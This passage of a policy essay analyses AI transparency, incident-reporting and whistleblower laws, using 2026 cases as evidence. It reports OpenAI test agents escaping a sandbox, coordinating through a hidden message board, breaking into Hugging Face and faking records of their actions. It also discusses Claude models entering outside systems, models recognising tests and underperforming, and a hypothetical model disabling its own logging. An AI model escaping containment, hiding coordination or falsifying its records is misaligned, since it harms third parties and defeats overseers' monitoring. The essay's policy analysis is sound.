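Moderates mostly want evidence from these laws. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 a year after it passed, says lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Disclosure helps by producing evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use when they write later rules. Companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and officials check the companies' claims about those practices.

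Someone who thinks careful development will probably succeed also has a reason to make companies keep their promises. Without a law, a company under pressure from a rival can quietly drop an expensive safeguard. Under SB 53, a company that drops a safeguard its framework still promises could be sued. Winter and Bullock add that reporting gives officials practice in collecting, analysing and securely sharing information about frontier models, which they would need under almost any later policy.

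Pessimists expect these laws to do little to make AI safer directly. They consider existing safety frameworks hopelessly inadequate for superintelligence and expect companies to abandon any that become inconvenient. But they think governments might halt development if an AI system did something frightening enough, and disclosure makes it more likely that people would find out. For example, a published test in which a model deceived its developer might persuade more legislators than essays about extinction risk would.

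These reasons lead to different views about who should see the information. A moderate who wants well-calibrated rules may be satisfied if a competent regulator reads the full results. A pessimist who wants public support for a halt needs the public to see them. Existing laws do less for the pessimist, because the most detailed European reports and the American summaries on internal use are confidential. None of the three regimes requires as much public reporting on internal systems as Daniel Kokotajlo wanted at a minimum. The EU's Model Report comes closest, but the full version goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

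### What the laws have produced so far

The main American companies had frameworks before any state required them. A comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with dates ranging from April 2025 to the week before Newsom signed SB 53. It lists none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. SB 53 added possible penalties for companies that break their frameworks.

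There is still little public evidence of how well companies comply. California's first annual reports are due from January 2027, and those on safety incidents and employees' complaints will contain only anonymised totals. Outsiders can look for contradictions between a company's framework and its release reports, but they can't see the summaries on internal use, where a breach might matter most.

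*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act. That is quick for a regulator, but requests are only the start of enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They had also asked for a team to follow developments at the frontier, because nobody at the office had that job.

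Disclosure laws did badly in their biggest test so far, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, which Wiener called a mistake. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The European Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so the episode is better evidence about the design of California's law than about Europe's.

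### Empty promises, tests that models recognise and the power to say no

Both state laws punish a company for breaking its framework but set no minimum for what the company must promise in it, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work, while a rival promises only "proportionate" safeguards. If both release equally dangerous models without outside tests, California's attorney general has a clear case against the first company and almost none against the second. A company can also replace a specific promise with a vague one without anyone's permission.

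Defenders of disclosure can answer that publication at least shows which companies are vague, so that customers, journalists and legislators can press them. New York requires detail, which should help, and its new office could add further requirements. The EU's code comes closer to setting a minimum. A framework must be "state-of-the-art", define levels of risk, justify what the company counts as acceptable and describe the safeguards for each level, so a promise of "proportionate safeguards" would not be enough. The objection is much more serious for the American laws, though the EU's minimum depends on a small office having the time and expertise to reject a bad framework.

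Test results can also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The EU's code treats the ability to recognise a test as a possible source of systemic risk, and its definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when a model detects an evaluation.

In the earlier example of a pessimist and a moderate, the test caught 80% of alignment failures, and a good result lowered the moderate's estimate of failure from 10% to 3%. If misaligned models often recognised the test, so that it caught only 25% of failures, a good result should lower the estimate only to about 9%. A moderate who didn't know this would still lower their estimate to 3%, and would be less worried than the evidence justified.

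Fuller disclosure can reduce this danger. The random samples in a Model Report might show officials that a model had remarked that it was being tested, which they couldn't learn from a summary score. The code also suggests that developers document how a test differs from real use, and it lists a model's written reasoning becoming less legible as an example of a change worth reporting to the AI Office. These measures work only while models leave readable traces of what they have noticed. A pessimist who expects superintelligence to fool any test will not find the measures reassuring, but would still rather have the samples than only a summary score.

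Even honest disclosure doesn't stop a dangerous release. Under SB 53, a company could publish a report describing a grave risk and release the model at the same time. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. The EU has more power to act on what it learns, since the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. But the Model Report may not arrive until release day. If the AI Office trusts the company, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, by which time millions of people might be using the model.

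Pessimists therefore value disclosure mainly for the stronger laws it might lead to. In late 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow down AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Pessimists hope for steps like this, but the bill is weak evidence that disclosure laws lead to them, because the attack on Hugging Face earlier that year had alarmed politicians independently of SB 53.

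## Reporting of AI safety incidents

Transparency laws mainly cover AI companies' plans and test results, while incident reporting covers what has gone wrong. Moderates want governments to collect reports of safety incidents, including escapes and close calls, so developers can learn from each other's failures. Pessimists want the reports for the same reason they want disclosure, to build support for a halt.

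A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. Researchers usually report vulnerabilities privately to the software's maker, who fixes them before anyone publishes the details. A worrying test result is evidence, gathered under controlled conditions, that a model could do something dangerous.

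One chain of events can include all four. In 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment while the company was testing how well the models could hack. When the agents first reached the internet in May, it was at most a near miss. By mid-July they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that by 8 July the company had told a software maker about a vulnerability the agents had used. It told the public about the agents 13 days later.

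### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the two laws define identically. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
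- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to tell either state unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

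The EU's code of practice, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. Companies have to send an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out New York's reporting rules, which take effect in January 2027.

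| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | The four kinds above | The same four kinds | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms |
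| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Harm, chain of events and response, then a root-cause analysis |
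| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Yearly summary | Anonymised totals from January 2027 | Anonymised totals from January 2028 | None in the code |

New York's original bill was broader. It covered theft of a model's weights, critical failures of technical controls and models acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An event had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to hurt anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was reasonable, because AI agents often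 do small things that nobody asked for, and a company could struggle to tell which ones matter. But the amended law avoids this problem by excluding most of the events that could warn a government in time.

### Lessons from aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach to Dulles airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings.

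Before an organisation can report an AI safety incident, someone has to detect it and tell a person with the authority to act. The organisation then files a report, analysts compare it with reports from elsewhere, and someone publishes the lesson. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can bypass their employers and write directly to NASA, which runs the reporting system and has no power to punish them. NASA removes names, looks for patterns, sends alerts about urgent hazards and adds reports to a public database. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

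AI has too few frontier developers to offer the anonymity that aviation's reporting system does. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an engineer could probably work out which of half a dozen AI companies had filed an anonymous report. Airlines also fly similar aircraft for decades, so a lesson from 1974 can still save lives years later, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Records of AI incidents may also be less reliable than flight recorders, because some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions.

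For pessimists, the biggest difference between aviation and AI is that aviation became safe through thousands of failures that the industry survived, whereas the first serious failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody to report it.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the agents had improvised a message board. They fixed the immediate security problem, and the fix happened to erase the messages. They then restarted the tests. The agents soon built a new message board and used it to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

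Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. Its investigators connected the agents to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It later concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had been running such monitoring on these tests.

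OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained faked records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale.

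The investigation was unusually open for an AI company, but OpenAI set its limits. The three investigators spent six days on its premises and focused mostly on 7–13 July. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their findings.

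Other companies soon disclosed their own incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The company found the cases by reviewing old test transcripts and urged other developers to do the same. Its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case, which Anthropic announced on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

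In the September assessment, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI had given, initially for eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

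CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Mission Local, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, but the incident became public only months later, when Reuters reported it.

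| Incident | How outsiders learned of it | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | None under SB 53, according to California, and unclear in the EU |
| Anthropic's four cases | Anthropic on 30 July and 9 September | Apparently none under SB 53 |
| Claude Mythos 5 in British tests | UK AI Security Institute on 4 August | No public ruling |
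| Meta's model | Company confirmation in August | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| Google's Gemini | Company confirmation in September | No public ruling |
| OpenAI agents on a German website | Reuters, months after the event | None under SB 53, according to Mission Local, and unclear in the EU |

### Whether the law required any reports

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage, so only the deception category could have applied.

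Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that deception is hard to define and that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply. They thought the last requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet.

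METR's findings, published after the hearing, strengthen the case for deception, because agents had researched how to fake and delete their own records. The question of catastrophic risk is still open. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible, which sounds like increased risk. But a company may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether the incident meets this test, and a report ought to start that kind of investigation. Arnold and Llerena make the same criticism of the law, and I think the fault is in the definition rather than in California's reading of it.

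European law is also unclear about whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its commitment covers "the entire model lifecycle". But the AI Act's duties begin once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI filed a report about the German website, but neither the company nor the Commission has explained which obligation it was meeting.

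Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after connecting it to its agents, well within even New York's 72-hour deadline. The delay that mattered was inside the company, between late May and July. Since then OpenAI has set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

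The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These claims don't depend on whether OpenAI had a duty to report. The suit could make companies more careful but also less candid, since OpenAI had volunteered much of what the public knows about the attack. Aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from punishment, but neither state's AI law does this.

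### Whether warnings depend on luck

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk. Incident reporting and security information sharing, treated as a single measure, ranked among the three best supported, along with risk assessments and outside audits before release. Between 70% and 91% of respondents agreed that it would be effective, depending on the type of risk. But the measure described in the survey included near misses, and the survey assumed competent regulators and good execution. None of the survey's four risk areas was loss of control, so it is weak evidence about the danger that most divides pessimists from moderates.

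Some pessimists rate incident reporting below safety testing because it depends on luck. There may be no serious incident before a catastrophe, or there may be one that goes unnoticed or comes too late.

The earlier example of preparing for a halt assumed that a clear warning arrives in 30% of the worlds where alignment would fail. Suppose that a serious incident happens early enough in 60% of those worlds, that someone notices 80% of these incidents, and that staff escalate 70% of those noticed. If governments hear about 90% of the escalated incidents, a warning reaches them in about 30% of the worlds. If they hear about only 30%, because the law is narrow and companies keep quiet, a warning reaches them in about 10% of the worlds, which is below the 12.5% minimum at which the moderate in that example would find preparing worthwhile.

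Luck mostly determines the first number, while companies and governments can improve the others. Someone who puts the first number near zero will still see little point in reporting. The events of summer 2026 are some evidence against that view, because AI systems did something alarming while people could still stop them. They also show how much can go wrong afterwards. Hugging Face happened to be a victim that could detect the attack, Anthropic's first search missed a case, and the German incident was not made public for months. More capable agents might also fake their records more thoroughly.

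The incidents changed what many moderates asked for. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, although it had another reason for caution: its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Scott Wiener joined other legislators in calling for companies to slow frontier development, but did not support a pause.

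The incidents gave pessimists, who already wanted a halt, a new argument for one and a reason not to wait for a clearer warning. One of the investigators came close to that argument in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the attack might be the last major warning shot.

Both camps can support a broader reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that reveal something unexpected, a dangerous capability or a failure of safeguards, without requiring proof of harm or deception. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. As with test results, the camps are more likely to disagree about publication. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some reports so that they have less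 reason to hide problems, but yearly anonymous totals would do little to help pessimists campaign.

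## Protection for employees who report dangers

Incident reporting depends on companies disclosing their own failures. If managers keep quiet, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. Whistleblower protection is meant to stop employers from firing, demoting or suing that employee for speaking up.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law may not apply

American whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect employees who report particular kinds of illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers those who report fraud against shareholders. But a company can build a dangerous AI system without breaking any law. Federal law does protect government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)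 describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body, and says it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

Contracts also discourage employees from reporting dangers. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even on the basis of public facts. AI companies also pay much of their staff's wages in equity, so employees who fall out with the company could lose a lot of money.

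Trade-secret law has the same gap as whistleblower law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people can reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who needs to reveal a secret to explain a danger that breaks no law can't rely on that exception.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements, but Sayidali and colleagues say the law had offered him little protection.

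In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If those channels failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter.

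### What the laws and the federal bill protect

California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while fixing a billing system is probably not covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The law does require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and tell directors about reports every quarter.

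New York has an older, broader law that legislators wrote without AI in mind. Unlike most states' laws, it protects people who report a danger even if the danger is legal.

Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report dangers at private AI companies. Employees could not sign away these protections or be forced to take disputes to private arbitration.

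The EU relies on its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states carry out through national laws. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against staff who tell authorities about systemic risks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's labour law | Federal bill | EU directive |
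| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Employees with duties concerning critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, self-employed contractors | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and others |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breach of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal a leading AI system | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
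| To whom | Managers, some colleagues, state attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, public bodies | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Company channels, AI Office, national authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Main remedies | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, civil penalty | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

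The federal bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an undated page that tracks the bill, lists it as being with the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had probably not had a vote on the Senate floor by mid-October, because Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were then still comparing a defence bill passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee. Protections could also pass through the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft on AI regulation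 with its own section on retaliation.

### A contractor who sees a model evade monitoring

Suppose a self-employed contractor at an AI company notices that a model has switched off part of the software that logs its actions and hidden the change. The company uses the model only internally. The contractor tells two managers, but they decline to report it. The contractor now wants to go to the authorities.

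In California, SB 53's whistleblower clauses would not protect a contractor who reported a danger, because they cover only employees. The contractor could still tell the Office of Emergency Services, which has to accept incident reports from the public, but the company could end the contract the next day.

An employee on the company's safety team would be better protected. If the model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk, the company had to report it within 15 days, and failing to do so would break the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. This helps greatly because even California's officials and outside lawyers can disagree about whether an incident qualifies, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

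A contractor working in New York would be protected if they reasonably believed that the model posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under the law, people should normally warn a supervisor before going to a public body, and the contractor has already warned theirs.

The federal bill would also cover the contractor, who could go to a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. But it would be hard to show a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill, but object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this phrase makes the whistleblower prove both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. The managers could say that they had patched the logging software and that this was an appropriate response. If the managers' silence broke only SB 53, it would not count as a violation,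 because the bill covers breaches of federal but not state law.

If the company ended the contract in retaliation, the contractor could complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the contractor could generally take the case to a federal jury. The contractor would only have to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have ended the contract anyway.

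The person in the example would not have this protection if they worked for an outside evaluator, such as METR, that had access to the model through an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill would not protect an evaluator's employee from the AI company, because that company neither employs nor pays them. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar problem. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary of the public company.

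In the EU, the contractor would be covered, but the directive protects only reports of breaches, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that a company has never put on the market. The contractor would still be protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the Act, even if they turned out to be wrong. If the authorities took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases, the contractor could go public. The contractor could go public immediately if the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A contractor in San Francisco could expect little help from these national laws.

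So the contractor's best protection today is in New York, under a law that predates the whole debate.

The federal remedies might also be too small for senior staff. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and another $1 million a year in shares, and wins a case two years after the company fires them. Double back pay on the salary comes to $1.6 million, but the researcher has also lost $2 million in shares. A court might award the shares too, but Gitau and colleagues say that case law is unsettled on equity that employees have not yet earned, and they want the bill to mention such equity explicitly. They would also protect employees' immigration status, since someone whose visa depends on the job could lose the right to stay in the country.

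### Why both camps want protection

Moderates value whistleblowers for making the other laws easier to enforce. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its safety framework, but may have no way to know that a confidential summary of internal use is false unless an employee reports it. Winter and Bullock expect protected reporting to "appropriate government offices" to impose negligible burdens on AI companies.

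Pessimists hope that whistleblowers, like incident reports, will build support for a halt. Employees could also expose secret violations of a treaty. Some pessimists see almost no downside to protecting whistleblowers, though they expect it to reduce extinction risk only slightly.

Support for whistleblower protection is broad but not very intense. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups signed a letter backing Grassley's bill. In a statement released by Senator Coons's office (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the bill, arguing that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of dangerous practices. But a September 2026 coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), left whistleblower protection out of its minimum demands. The signatories, who included the Future of Life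 Institute and Consumer Reports, said only that it deserved Congress's attention. They put binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws first.

### What employees' warnings have changed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the best-known warning since 2025 without using a protected channel. In September 2026 he resigned and posted a letter on X about the danger of AI escaping human control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. Dario Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. No binding legislation followed that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,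 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Coxon's letter shows that an insider can get politicians' attention, though it came soon after the summer's break-ins, which had already alarmed many of them. The letter is not evidence that whistleblower laws work, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects insiders who write to the public.

Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators, said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety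 organisations. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email through permissions she no longer needed and had been unable to get removed. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. Another gap in the law is that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who report to outside evaluators. SB 53 might protect the researchers if they could show that concerns they had raised with managers about a catastrophic danger contributed to the firings, but it doesn't cover their conversations with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a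 voluntary accord that committed companies to work with outside evaluators.

Retaliation is hard to prove even when the timing looks suspicious. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise.

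None of these cases shows a protected disclosure changing a company's conduct or a government's policy. A successful confidential report might never become public, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that the laws do nothing. California's anonymised yearly totals may not show whether the laws have an effect.

### Security leaks and marginal evidence

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. An employee who published how OpenAI's agents had escaped, before the software maker fixed the vulnerability, would have helped other attackers. Details of a training method could help a rival, which would also worry people concerned about competition with China.

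This is mainly an argument against publication. An official can receive the same information in confidence, and an employee with a safe official channel has less reason to call a journalist. The federal bill would also protect people who report poor security, which could prevent a theft. Gitau and colleagues still want the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Pessimists, who want the public to see the evidence, have more reason than moderates to support that protection.

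Even a few more reports from employees could make a difference, though some people doubt this because the public already has plenty of evidence that AI companies behave badly. In the earlier example of incident reporting, a narrow law and secretive companies left governments with a warning in only about 10% of the worlds where alignment would fail. If employees reported one in ten of the early incidents that someone at a company noticed but governments would not otherwise hear about, governments would receive a warning in about 14% of those worlds. That is just above the 12.5% at which the moderate finds preparing for a halt worthwhile.

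That calculation overstates the value of an employee's report by counting it as equal to a company's. If the company disputes the employee's account, officials may need access to the company's records before they can act on the warning.

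## Chip export controls and the different reasons for backing them

Disclosure laws, incident reports and whistleblowers help governments learn what AI companies are doing, while export controls limit what some of those companies can do. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. People who want to halt frontier development and people who want America to build superintelligence first both support these controls, though their goals are incompatible.

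### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence and how officials should judge applications. Officials refuse nearly every application under a presumption of denial, but consider each one on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy while leaving the list of controlled goods as it is.

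BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting a different precision. Exporters need a licence to send China a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more. A second test divides the score by the chip's area, because otherwise a company could get around the limit by selling several small chips that together do the work of a big one.

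Controls on chipmaking machines act more slowly than controls on chips, but their effects last longer because a machine can keep producing chips for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted these machines on 7 October 2022 and revised the limits a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The Dutch company ASML can still sell China some deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which are less advanced than those that print the best chips.

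The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims authority over many products that foreign companies make with American technology or software, including practically all advanced chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended that claim to more goods. This authority lets BIS restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Since January 2025, chip factories have also had to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved company designed it.

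BIS keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Such lists are easy to get around. For example, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that companies can sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the American affiliate of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur, because the controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

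### Four years of tightening, loosening and tightening again

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
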